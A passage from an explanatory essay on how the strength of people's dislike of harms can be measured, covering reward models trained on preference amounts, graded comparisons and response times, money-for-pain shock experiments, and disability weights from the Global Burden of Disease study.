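The most direct test used chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also say which chatbot they preferred overall. A method that used the amounts picked the labeller's preferred chatbot in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method that used only the order. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the method that used the amounts was right 92% of the time and the other 33% of the time, with a tie counting as right for both.

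Whitfill and Slocum next trained full chatbots. They compared direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version that uses amounts. The new version scored 50% higher when a simulated labeller supplied exact amounts, but the results with real labellers were more mixed.

| Measure | Trained on order | Trained on amounts |
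|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer that labellers preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The chatbot trained on amounts did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as one would hope. Its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures, and when they changed one training setting, the payment-weighted scores became 47.2% for order and 75.6% for amounts.

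There were only five labellers, and only one of them judged each item used in training. On a small set of items that several people judged, they agreed about 67% of the time. The payments were hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that real and hypothetical payments are usually not very different. For some items, the labellers didn't use money and instead rated each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Whitfill and Slocum also rescaled each labeller's amounts to have the same spread, which would hide whether one labeller cared more than another about everything. What Ines would pay to avoid a broken wrist also depends on how much money she has, which is one of the general problems with using money as a measure.

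### Much worse or slightly worse

Researchers can also offer people a few grades, such as "much worse", "worse", "slightly worse" and "about the same". The researchers then have to decide how far apart the grades are, and AI developers have mostly done this by hand. The developers of the language model Llama 2, for example, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for grades from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Other developers, who had no systematic way of choosing the numbers, turned the grades into probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

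Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn the spacing from the answers, using a method called ordinal regression. The gap between two options' scores is a position on a line, and thresholds divide the line into grades. Because answers are noisy, the same gap can produce different grades. Training finds the scores and thresholds that make the recorded grades most probable.

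Suppose that Ines's thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, so that a gap above 3 counts as "much worse". The wrist is 2.2 above the theft, so the probability that she calls it "much worse" is 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 2.2)), or 31%. For the lost hand, with a gap of 4.6, the probability is 83%. A few dozen graded answers would distinguish these gaps. Grades let a researcher measure larger gaps than plain comparisons do, but grades saturate too, because the top one has no upper limit. Ines would say "much worse" nearly every time whether the gap was 9 or 20.

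The same problem appears in training. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once a model grades every training example correctly, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by ever larger numbers keeps improving the fit. They prevent this by adding a penalty for large thresholds. The size of the learned gaps therefore depends partly on a penalty the developer chooses.

They trained models on two public datasets in which people had graded pairs of chatbot answers on a seven-point scale. On 448 test pairs from one dataset, their best method predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best model trained with hand-picked numbers, with thresholds fitted afterwards, got 16.1% exactly right and 48.7% within one grade. On validation data from the other dataset, the new method got about 55% exactly right and about 85% within one grade. Learning the spacing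 helps, but even the better model often gets the exact grade wrong.

The method's advantage was less clear on standard benchmarks for reward models, where it had the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of benchmark, dataset and language model. Those benchmarks check only whether a reward model puts the better answer first. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving every training label up or down one grade at random, as far as the scale allowed. The average score on one benchmark was 0.846 with the altered labels and 0.843 with the original ones. They take this as evidence that the method is robust to careless grading. It also suggests that a reward model can do well on the benchmark with rather poor information about strength.

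### How long people hesitate

A computer can record how long people take to answer, which requires nothing extra from them. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and more slowly when they find the two nearly equal, so response time could indicate how strong a preference is.

Psychologists often describe such decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence about which option is better builds up in the person's mind. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in utility, u, but random noise pushes it back and forth. The person answers when the evidence reaches either of two barriers, each a distance a from the starting point. A cautious person's barriers are further away, so they answer more slowly and more consistently. If a researcher ignores response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, as *Preference Learning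 with Response Time* (2025) and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) note.

Li and colleagues use a simple consequence of the model. If answers count as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second, then

average answer / average decision time = u / a

This equation remains useful when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose the barrier is at 1 and a person picks the first option 99% of the time. In the model's units, her average decision time is 0.43 seconds. If the difference in utility doubles, she picks the first option 99.99% of the time and her average decision time falls to 0.22 seconds. A researcher would need several hundred answers to notice the change in her choices, but could see from a few dozen that her decision time had halved.

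Li and colleagues tested this with three datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and then simulated people with the fitted values. Their method identified a simulated person's favourite option more accurately with choices and response times than with choices alone. Because the simulated people were built to follow the model, these results don't establish that the method works on real people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) extends the approach to groups of labellers with different preferences, again assuming that each labeller follows the model.

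Real response times also depend on how fast someone reads, how long the text is and whether they are interrupted. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore based ResponseRank on the weaker assumption that faster answers tend to indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as one person's answers about texts of similar length. The method uses only the order of the response times within each group.

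Suppose Ines takes 0.8 seconds to say that losing a hand is worse than the theft, 1.2 seconds for the wrist and 2.3 seconds for the messages. ResponseRank lists the three comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy entry with a gap of zero at the end. It then calculates how probable this list is, by treating it as a series of picks in which each remaining entry is chosen next with a probability proportional to exp(gap). With the Bradley–Terry gaps from the table, the exponentials are 99, 9 and 3, plus 1 for the dummy, so the list has a probability of

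99/112 × 9/13 × 3/4 ≈ 0.46

Training adjusts the severities to make the observed lists more probable. The dummy entry pushes every gap to be positive, so the model also learns which harm in each pair is worse. For a list with only one comparison, the method is the same as Bradley–Terry.

Ranking the gaps between harms by size gives much more information than ranking the harms themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a result from the 1950s that, under reasonable assumptions, that ranking is enough to determine utilities on an interval scale. The question is whether response times reveal it.

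In simulations, ResponseRank performed as well as Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data, and it did much worse when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times. They then trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers, with four people judging each pair. They scored these models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Source of information about strength | RewardBench 2 score |
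|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated grade, "clear" or "slight" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Real response times worked no better than random numbers, and using them gave worse results than using no information about strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be the cause, because the recorded times included grading the answers and writing justifications as well as choosing. That is plausible, but it needs a test on data with simpler questions. The stated grades gave a small improvement that could easily be due to chance.

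Agreement among raters helped most. But agreement is largely a choice share across four people, with extra weight for clear preferences, so it has the same weakness as other choice shares. All four raters would probably agree about both the spelling error and the medical advice. Response times could even make the spelling error look worse than the medical advice, since anyone can spot a misspelt word at once but may take a minute to realise that the advice is dangerous.

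## What does the price people put on pain reveal?

Prices can show how strong a dislike is more directly than comparisons can, especially if people have to pay them. The labellers for CardinalPrefs named amounts but didn't have to pay them. Experimenters who study pain can use real money and real harm, because a mild electric shock is safe to give and easy to repeat.

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, had people trade money against shocks. According to Oxford University's press release, *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, the experimenters recruited 80 pairs of adults and randomly made one member of each pair the decider and the other the receiver. Neither knew who the other was. Everyone first received mildly painful but tolerable shocks, matched to their own pain threshold.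 The experimenters told each decider that the receiver's shocks would match the receiver's own threshold.

Each decider then sat alone at a computer and made 150–160 choices, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. In half of the choices the decider would get the shocks, and in the other half the receiver would. The decider got the money either way. At the end, the experimenters carried out just one of the choices. It could be any of them, so the deciders had a reason to take them all seriously, and they weren't sore from earlier choices when they made later ones. The choices were secret, which removed the fear of blame or revenge.

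### An exchange rate between money and pain

Crockett and colleagues summarise each decider's choices with a number κ (kappa), which they call harm aversion. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give the simplest version of the model. If the more harmful option offers Δm more money and Δs more shocks, the value of switching to it is

V = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

The formula for noisily rational choice then turns V into the probability that the decider switches, 1 / (1 + exp(−β × V)). At κ = 0 the decider accepts any number of shocks for a little more money. As κ approaches 1, they give up more and more money to avoid a single shock.

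The price of a shock is the amount of extra money per extra shock that leaves the decider indifferent. At that price V is zero, so (1 − κ) × Δm = κ × Δs, and therefore

Δm / Δs = κ / (1 − κ)

If we count money in pounds, a κ of 0.3 gives a price of 0.3/0.7, or 43p, and a κ of 0.5 gives a price of £1. The table applies the model to the choice between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15, with β set to 1.

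| κ | Price of one shock | Value of taking 3 more shocks for £5 more | Chance of taking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | £0.43 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 0.5 | £1.00 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0.7 | £2.33 | −0.6 | 35% |

The price is easier to interpret than κ. The price more than doubles between κ = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, and κ also depends on the currency unit. Someone with a price of 35p has a κ of 0.26 if we count in pounds and 0.97 if we count in pence.

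This method avoids two problems with plain comparisons. If nearly everyone refuses an offer, the experimenter can raise the money until the choices split evenly, instead of measuring strength from a few mistaken choices. The price at that point doesn't depend on β, so someone who chooses carelessly doesn't automatically seem to mind the shocks less. And because receiving no shocks has a price of zero, the prices form a ratio scale, on which one shock can be twice as bad as another. The simple model assumes that every additional shock is equally bad, which seems doubtful after 19 shocks.

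The model describes most choices well. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used a version that also allowed losses to count for more than gains. In two drug studies, with 89 and 86 volunteers who each made 172 choices, it correctly predicted 84% and 85% of the choices. The researchers appear to have fitted the model to these same choices, which is an easier test than predicting new ones.

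### Hurting a stranger costs more

Most deciders wanted more money to hurt a stranger than to be hurt themselves, a pattern Crockett and colleagues call hyperaltruism. The table gives the average prices per shock from the press release and from the placebo group of the first drug study.

| Measure | Shock to oneself | Shock to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, money given up to prevent a shock | 20p | 40p |
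| 2014, money required to add a shock | 30p | 50p |
| 2015, price from the model | 35p | 44p |

Suppose a system watched Ines turn down 45p to give a stranger a shock that she would have taken herself for 35p. If the stranger is much like her, a system that treated her refusal as evidence of how much the stranger dislikes shocks would overestimate that dislike. With the figures in the first row of the table, its estimate would be twice as high as it should be. This mistake is unsafe because a system that overestimates one harm will accept too much of another to avoid it.

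To correct the estimate, we need to know why the price is higher. The price alone can't show this, because it is a ratio between the badness of the pain and the value of the money. Other people's pain may weigh more with the decider, or money earned by hurting someone may be worth less to them. Yu and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study that favoured the second explanation. Brain regions that respond to pain reacted to the prospect of shocks, but the size of that reaction didn't predict who was hyperaltruistic. In hyperaltruistic people, the dorsal striatum, which is part of the brain's valuation network, responded less to money gained from shocking others. If this is right, much of the difference between 20p and 40p reflects the decider's distaste for the money, not the receiver's pain.

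An experiment by Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, complicates that explanation. They asked 63 people to accept or reject combinations of money and shocks, and varied who received each. As in the earlier work, participants accepted fewer offers when a stranger took the shocks and they kept the money than when they got both. But they accepted about as few when the stranger got both, even though they had no shameful profit to avoid. The result fits another suggestion by Crockett and colleagues, that people are cautious because they can't be sure how bad a shock is for somebody else. But people may also care less about money that goes to a stranger, which could also explain the result.

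Participants were most reluctant to take shocks when the stranger got the money. Those who refused to profit from a stranger's pain were not especially likely to take shocks to earn money for a stranger. So Ines's price for her own pain depends on who gets paid. These experiments don't show that people generally put strangers first. In the 2014 experiment, participants gave only 20% of their winnings to charity on average.

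The difference between the prices people put on their own pain and on other people's also varies in size. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others* (2022), participants from 63 pairs bid money to reduce pain. Average bids were 8.06 units for themselves, 9.30 for a romantic partner and 9.53 for a stranger. They bid less than 20% more for other people than for themselves, compared with a 100% premium for preventing shocks to others in the 2014 experiment, so no single correction would work for both.

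### Imagined money and imagined pain

In some situations, people let strangers suffer a lot of pain in return for money. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people £20 each and asked them to make 20 decisions. For each decision, a participant could spend up to £1 to weaken a shock to another person, and spending the full £1 cancelled it. Participants had met this person and had felt a sample shock at the lowest level. After each decision, they watched what they believed was live video of the person's hand reacting, but the experimenters had recorded it earlier with an accomplice. At the end, a random draw multiplied the money they had kept by up to ten.

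Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do.

| Group | Average amount kept, out of £20 | Share who kept anything |
|---|---|---|
| Real money, apparently real shocks | £12.52 | 100% |
| Short written scenario | £1.53 | 7% |

FeldmanHall and colleagues had also described both versions to 88 other people, and 74% of them predicted that participants would be kinder when the stakes were real. A system that asked people how they would treat others would have been badly wrong, and asking them to predict other people's behaviour would not have helped.

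Making the scenario more detailed brought the answers closer to real behaviour. FeldmanHall and colleagues tried a longer written description, then a version in which participants worked through all 20 rounds on a computer, and then one in which they also met the other person and felt the sample shock. People kept more money at each step. The last group had no real money and knew that nobody would be shocked, but they kept about as much as people who believed everything was real. With only 15 people in one group and 20 in the other, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the short scenario seems to have failed mainly because it lacked detail, which researchers can add without hurting anyone.

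The roughly eightfold difference may exaggerate the problem. The short scenario asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money, while the real task let them choose an amount in every round. The short scenario's wording encourages people to give everything or nothing, but that can't easily explain the steady increase across the more detailed versions.

The results also don't contradict hyperaltruism as directly as they seem to. People in the real version spent an average of £7.48, or about 37p a round. If every multiplier from 1 to 10 was equally likely, each pound they kept was worth £5.50 on average, so they gave up about £2 in expected winnings per round. That is more than the 40p Crockett's deciders gave up to prevent a shock, although the shocks were different and most of these payments weakened a shock rather than preventing it. FeldmanHall and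 colleagues also never gave participants a choice about shocks to themselves, so their experiment can't show whether people would pay more to prevent their own pain than a stranger's.

For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can report how much they dislike being hurt. A participant who imagines protecting a stranger may give the answer that makes them look good, but Ines has less reason to do that when asked about her own wrist. The caution matters more for online versions of the shock task. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues (2020) asked participants to imagine shocks about as painful as an injection at the doctor's, and calculated a κ from their choices. They used the same formula as in the laboratory, but the price people put on a stranger's shocks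 may differ when both the money and the shocks are imaginary.

### Paying to avoid pain and being paid to accept it

The 2014 prices also depend on the direction of the trade. People gave up 20p to prevent a shock to themselves but wanted 30p to accept an extra one. Economists call the first amount willingness to pay and the second willingness to accept.

The 2015 paper's version of the model can produce this difference with a loss-aversion factor λ (lambda), which multiplies the weight given to anything that gets worse. When somebody pays to prevent a shock, the money is the loss, so the price is κ / ((1 − κ) × λ). When they take money for an additional shock, the pain is the loss, so the price is λ × κ / (1 − κ), which is λ² times the first. Prices of 20p and 30p imply a λ of about 1.2 and an underlying price, κ / (1 − κ), of about 24p. This calculation is rough because it treats group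 averages as if they came from one person.

The right price for a system to use depends on what the system is doing, so it may not be the underlying price. If an assistant is deciding whether to spend Ines's money on a better bicycle lock, the relevant amount is what she would be willing to pay. If it's deciding whether to read her messages to help a stranger, she would lose privacy she already has, so the relevant amount is what she would accept in return. Using her willingness to pay instead would treat the stranger's access as the default and make Ines buy her privacy back. The two amounts could be very far apart, because she can't pay more than she can raise but could refuse any amount offered to her.

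### The value of the money

If Ines's price for a shock is 35p, a richer neighbour who minds the shock just as much might have a price of 70p, simply because a pound matters half as much to him. A system that compared their prices would estimate that he suffered twice as much, and if it had to shock one of them, it would always choose Ines. Adding up prices therefore systematically directs harm towards people with less money.

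Comparing one person's prices with each other is safer. If Ines's price for one pain is three times her price for another, her wealth largely cancels out of that ratio because it affects both prices in much the same way. This works only for small sums, such as a few pence. If Ines had to spend her rent money to avoid an injury, each additional pound would matter more to her than the last, so her price would understate how much worse the injury is than a shock.

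The drug studies show the same ambiguity. Citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin, raised the price of a shock from 35p to 60p for oneself and from 44p to 73p for others. It didn't change pain thresholds. The volunteers may have minded the same sensation more, in which case the higher price correctly measures a stronger dislike. But both prices rose by around 70%, as we would also expect if money had come to matter less. Crockett and colleagues interpret the result as a change in how people weigh unpleasant outcomes against attractive ones, and choices between money and shocks can't show which of the two came to matter more or less.

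### Prices depend on the other pains on offer

Even for one person with a fixed amount of money, pain may not have a stable price. In *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009) describe an auction in which participants could buy relief from pain. The price of avoiding a pain depended on the other pains on offer. This challenges the stable trade-off between money and relief that, they note, people usually assume when they put a financial value on pain.

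Suppose one researcher sells Ines relief from a sting or a pinprick, and another sells her relief from the same sting or a burn. If the sting seems bad next to the pinprick and mild next to the burn, she might pay 60p to avoid it in the first study and 30p in the second. A system that merged the two price lists would have two severities for one sting, and might rank a pain from the first study above a worse one from the second. Asking about all the harms in one session would make the prices consistent, but they would still depend on which harms the researcher had included.

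These prices may be unstable because the pain itself feels different in each situation, rather than because participants misjudge a single true price. In *The importance of context*, Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) gave 16 volunteers moderate pain in two situations. The volunteers rated it as pleasant when the alternative was worse, but it felt bad when it was the worst they could get. If feelings shift this much, a different price in each situation could be accurate, and it would be a mistake to attach one severity to "moderate pain" without recording what else could have happened. The study was small, and relief at escaping something worse probably helps less with pain that lasts for weeks, such as that of a broken wrist.

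### Wages for dangerous work

Experimenters can't inflict serious injuries, but some employers pay people to risk them. Economists use the additional pay to calculate a value of a statistical life. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one has an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays €1,000 more. Dividing the additional pay by the additional risk gives

€1,000 / 0.0001 = €10 million

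In a group of 10,000 such workers, we would expect one more death a year, and together they receive €10 million for taking the risk. Governments use such figures to decide how much a safety measure should cost. The figure describes a trade between money and a small risk, so it doesn't mean that any of the workers would agree to die for €10 million. Applying it to larger risks assumes that workers would want 100 times as much money for a risk 100 times as large.

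The calculation is also subject to the difficulties of learning from behaviour. The workers have to know the risk, and economists have to separate the pay for danger from the pay for skill, night shifts and unpleasant surroundings. If the dangerous job is the only one in town, it may pay no premium, and the calculation would then imply that people there don't mind the risk of death. This is the same problem as the locked gate on Ines's walk home, and low income makes it worse.

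Most of the harms on a list like Ines's have no market that would reveal a price. Nobody earns higher wages for a known yearly chance that a stranger will read their messages. A company that monitors its employees' email might have to pay them a little more, but they know about the monitoring and have agreed to it. People dislike harms like snooping and theft partly because they haven't agreed to them, and a price they accept voluntarily doesn't measure that part of the dislike. The shock experiments have the same limit when deciders price their own pain, because they can turn the money down.

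## How have injuries and illnesses been put on one scale?

Hardly any illness has a market price, and any such price would partly reflect how much money the patients had. Health economists therefore often measure illness in lost years of healthy life. They give each health state, such as blindness or a broken arm, a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death), and multiply it by the years a person spends in that state. Ten years in a state with a weight of 0.10 count the same as one lost year of healthy life, as *Mapping EQ-5D utilities to GBD 2010 and GBD 2013 disability weights* explains. Adding the years lost to early death gives a total in disability-adjusted life years, which policymakers use to compare diseases and set priorities.

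The weights must form a ratio scale because the calculation counts a year with a weight of 0.2 as exactly twice as bad as a year with a weight of 0.1.

### Trading pain against death

Many of the older studies asked people to make trades involving death. Suppose Ines's broken wrist has healed badly and will hurt for the rest of her life, which she expects to last another 40 years.

In the standard gamble, a researcher offers someone with an injured wrist a treatment that will either cure her completely or kill her at once, and varies the odds until she can't decide whether to take it. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method with full health at one end of the scale and death at the other. If she is indifferent when the treatment has a 5% chance of killing her, the injury has a weight of 0.05.

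In the time trade-off, she chooses between 40 years with the bad wrist and a shorter life in full health. If 36 healthy years seem just as good to her, she would give up 4 years out of 40, so the weight is 0.10.

In the person trade-off, the researcher asks her about other people, for example how many people with wrists like hers a hospital would have to cure to do as much good as saving one life. If she says 50, the weight is 1/50, or 0.02.

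These answers are invented, but Ines could give all three without contradicting herself, because each trade involves something besides the wrist. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) list risk aversion, time preference and inequality aversion among the attitudes that can complicate such answers, in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. If Ines hates gambling with her life, she will refuse even a small risk of death, and the standard gamble will make the wrist look milder than it is. In the time trade-off, she gives up the last years of her life, which may matter less to her now. If she values each year 3% less than the one before, the last 4 of the 40 years hold only about 5% of the total value, so the same answer implies a weight of about 0.05. In the person trade-off, she may think hospitals should save lives before easing pain. Somebody who thought no number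 of painful wrists could outweigh a life would give the wrist a weight of zero, however much she minded her own.

Published weights vary widely. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) compared 22 sets of weights and found values from 0.047 to 0.725 for paraplegia and from 0.147 to 0.83 for severe depression. The kind of trade-off people were asked to make explains only part of this variation. The studies also asked different kinds of people and described the conditions differently. The lowest weight for paraplegia, for example, was for patients who had received treatment.

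### States worse than death

People consider some states worse than death, but the 0 to 1 scale stops at death, which has a weight of 1. Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, used the standard gamble in a survey of 2,728 people. Before the gamble, they asked each participant whether the state was worse than being dead. If the participant said yes, the researchers skipped the gamble and gave the state a weight of 1.

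A researcher could instead offer a choice between certain death and a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise leaves the person in the bad state. With death at 0 and full health at 1, a person who is indifferent has a utility u for the bad state such that

p × 1 + (1 − p) × u = 0, so u = −p / (1 − p)

If p is 20%, the utility is −0.25 and the weight is 1.25. If p is 90%, the utility is −9 and the weight is 10, so a few people with extreme answers could determine the average. Capping the weight at 1 avoids this, but then a state that is slightly worse than death gets the same weight as prolonged torture.

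The cap can also distort the weights of mild states. In the Korean survey, the standard gamble gave a mild infection a weight of 0.208. Taken literally, this means people would accept a one in five risk of dying to be rid of the infection, which is hard to believe even though they had to imagine having it for life. Only about 32 people valued each state on average, and anyone who misread the opening question and called the infection worse than death counted as a 1 in the average. The gamble also started at even odds and moved in steps of 5 percentage points, so participants had to turn down many offers before reaching a low risk of death, and some may have stopped early.

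### Asking who is healthier

The best-known weights come from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. In its 1996 version, a panel of ten health experts evaluated 483 health states. They used the person trade-off for a small set of conditions and then placed the others between them. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* describes one form of the trade-off, which compared extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people who had a disabling condition. To give blindness a weight above zero, an expert had to treat a year of a blind person's life as worth less than a year of a sighted person's. Critics objected to the method and to letting so few experts decide.

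For the 2010 edition, Salomon and colleagues asked the public an easier question. They briefly described each of 220 health states in everyday words. Respondents read about two people and said which one was healthier. *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states* (Charalampous, Maas and Haagsma, 2024) includes a typical pair from a later survey of the same kind. One person has severe pain, extreme fatigue, weight loss and high anxiety. The other gets chest pain during strenuous activity, and it goes away after a short rest. Respondents imagine that both people will have these problems for life.

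Interviewers asked 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States such questions, and another 16,328 people took part online. In the interviews, each person compared 15 random pairs drawn from 108 of the health states. A probit regression, the statistical form of Thurstone's model, turned 379,492 answers into a position on a line for each state.

The line had no zero and didn't include death. To add both, the researchers asked some of the online respondents a version of the person trade-off about 30 of the states. Ock and colleagues copied the format. In their version, one programme saves 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly, and another saves between 1,500 and 10,000 people from an illness that doesn't kill. Respondents say which programme does more good. If someone finds the two equally good when the second programme helps 5,000 people, the non-fatal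 illness has a weight of 1,000/5,000, or 0.2.

Salomon and colleagues then fitted a formula that links a state's position on the line, s, to its weight, w:

ln(w / (1 − w)) = a + b × s

The 30 anchored states determine a and b, and the formula then gives the weights of all 220 states. The table shows some of these weights alongside those from the 2013 edition.

| Health state | 2010 edition | 2013 edition |
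|---|---|---|
| Mildly impaired distance vision | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Infertility in someone with no children | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Broken forearm bone, short term | 0.065 | 0.028 |
| Blindness | 0.195 | 0.187 |
| Moderate depression | 0.406 | 0.396 |
| Severe multiple sclerosis | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.756 | 0.778 |

A broken wrist is usually a break in one of the forearm bones. If it takes six weeks to heal, the 2010 disability weight makes it as bad as losing 2.7 days of healthy life, and the 2013 weight reduces that to 1.2 days. The description of the injury hadn't changed, but the later edition added answers from 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, who rated several kinds of fracture as milder than earlier respondents had. Most other weights hardly changed. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) report the difference in fracture ratings in *Disability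 weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* but don't explain it, because they hadn't designed the study to find the reason.

### The weak link to death

The comparisons establish which states are worse and roughly how they are spaced, but the claim that one state is ten times as bad as another depends on the formula, especially on b. Suppose four states are equally spaced along the line and the worst has a weight of 0.5. If each step down divides w / (1 − w) by 3, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.036. If each step divides it by 4, they are 0.5, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.015. The mildest state's weight is less than half as large in the second case, even though people's comparisons of the states are the same.

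The questions about life-saving programmes are therefore crucial, but they work badly. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues included them in the European survey but found them unfeasible (*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, 2015). In the analysis for the 2013 edition, the pattern of replies suggested that many people had answered at random, so Salomon and colleagues reused the anchoring answers from the 2010 online survey, where 93% of respondents had gone beyond secondary school. Even good answers would give little information about mild states. In the Korean version, the second programme never helps more than 10,000 people, so an answer can show that a weight is below 0.1 but not how far below. More than a quarter of the 220 weights in the 2010 edition are below 0.05.

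Ock and colleagues valued the same health states in four ways, which shows how much the scale depends on the method.

| Method | Mild infection | Terminal illness, with medication | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 0.208 | 0.443 | 2 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.221 | 0.637 | 3 |
| Comparisons that include death and full health | 0.111 | 0.733 | 7 |
| Comparisons anchored by life-saving programmes | 0.232 | 0.376 | 1.6 |
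| Global Burden of Disease, 2010 edition | 0.005 | 0.508 | 100 |

All five methods agree that dying is worse than a mild infection, but their estimates of how many times worse range from less than 2 to about 100. Ock and colleagues preferred the comparisons that included death and full health, partly because they need no separate anchor. But those comparisons have the problem of near-unanimous answers, because nearly everybody will say that a person with a mild infection is healthier than a dead one. A system could safely use these tables to choose between two illnesses that are far apart on the scale, but using them to decide how many mild infections are as bad as one terminal illness would be much riskier.

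### A few words about deafness

In the 2010 edition, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033, about the same as moderately impaired distance vision. In the 2013 edition its weight was 0.215, slightly worse than blindness. The researchers had rewritten the description to add the social effects of deafness, namely difficulty in communicating and relating to other people. Treated spinal cord injuries below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after the researchers added incontinence to the description. The change of respondents can't explain jumps this large, because the weights of the states in both editions correlated at 0.992.

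Both hearing weights are open to question. Respondents who read the short description may not have thought of the isolation, which would make 0.033 too low. But the longer description presents a deaf person as isolated, and whether she is depends partly on whether the people around her can sign. The severities a system learned from descriptions would depend on what the writer chose to mention, and Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that short descriptions always leave something out.

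Asking more people doesn't solve this. A Chinese study used the same method with 468,541 respondents. Hampton, Haigh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Letter to the editor* that complete hearing loss came out milder in that study than severe or profound loss, even though its description was clearly worse. Tuberculosis with HIV also came out milder than tuberculosis alone.

The descriptions usually leave out the cause of a problem on purpose. Drug dependence was an exception in the 2010 edition, and its weights were much higher than in earlier work, up to 0.64 for opioids. Salomon and colleagues suspect that naming the drug led some respondents to disapprove of the person described or to assume that she had other illnesses. But Charalampous and colleagues found that people rated disturbed sleep about the same whether or not the description mentioned an environmental source.

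### Health or wellbeing?

Salomon and colleagues wanted to measure loss of health, so they asked which person is healthier. They distinguish loss of health from loss of welfare, meaning everything that makes a person's life go worse. Their question doesn't match any row of Ines's table, because it isn't about what she would dislike or what she would give up to prevent it.

The philosopher John Broome argues for measuring the burden of disease by its effects on wellbeing. Supporters of this approach say that health can't be separated from the rest of a person's life. For example, a stiff finger matters more to a violinist than to a singer, so it's hard to say how bad it is without knowing what the person does. On this view, a measure of health alone leaves out much of why illness matters.

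Hausman (2012), in *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease*, argues against Broome that the measure should be health rather than welfare. Salomon and colleagues give two reasons for the same choice. First, law and public policy already treat health as special, and 135 national constitutions mention it or a right to it. Second, health loss is likely to vary less between societies than welfare loss, which is a good reason to use it when comparing diseases worldwide. For example, two people who each lose a leg lose the same amount of health, but the one with disability insurance may lose much less welfare.

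Wellbeing is a better target than health for a system meant to avoid hurting people, and the difference is large. In the 2013 edition, infertility in someone with no children has a weight of 0.008 and mild low back pain has a weight of 0.020. Those weights are reasonable as a measure of who is healthier. But someone who badly wants a child would probably accept a lifetime of mild back pain to have one, and a system that treated the weights as strengths of dislike would make her infertile rather than give her back pain. Earlier weights, which didn't clearly separate health from wellbeing, put infertility at 0.18 and blindness at 0.60. Salomon and colleagues think that asking only about health may partly explain why the weight for blindness fell to about 0.20.

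### The weights in use now

Later editions of the Global Burden of Disease study kept much of the 2013 table. *Hearing Loss Prevalence, Years Lived With Disability, and Hearing Aid Use*, which reports results from the 2019 edition, lists weights of 0.011 for near vision loss and 0.451 for terminal liver cancer. The 2013 table has the same weights for near vision loss and for cancer that has spread. The 2019 edition also added a "moderately severe" grade of hearing loss. No survey had covered that grade, so its weight is an average of the weights for the grades on either side.

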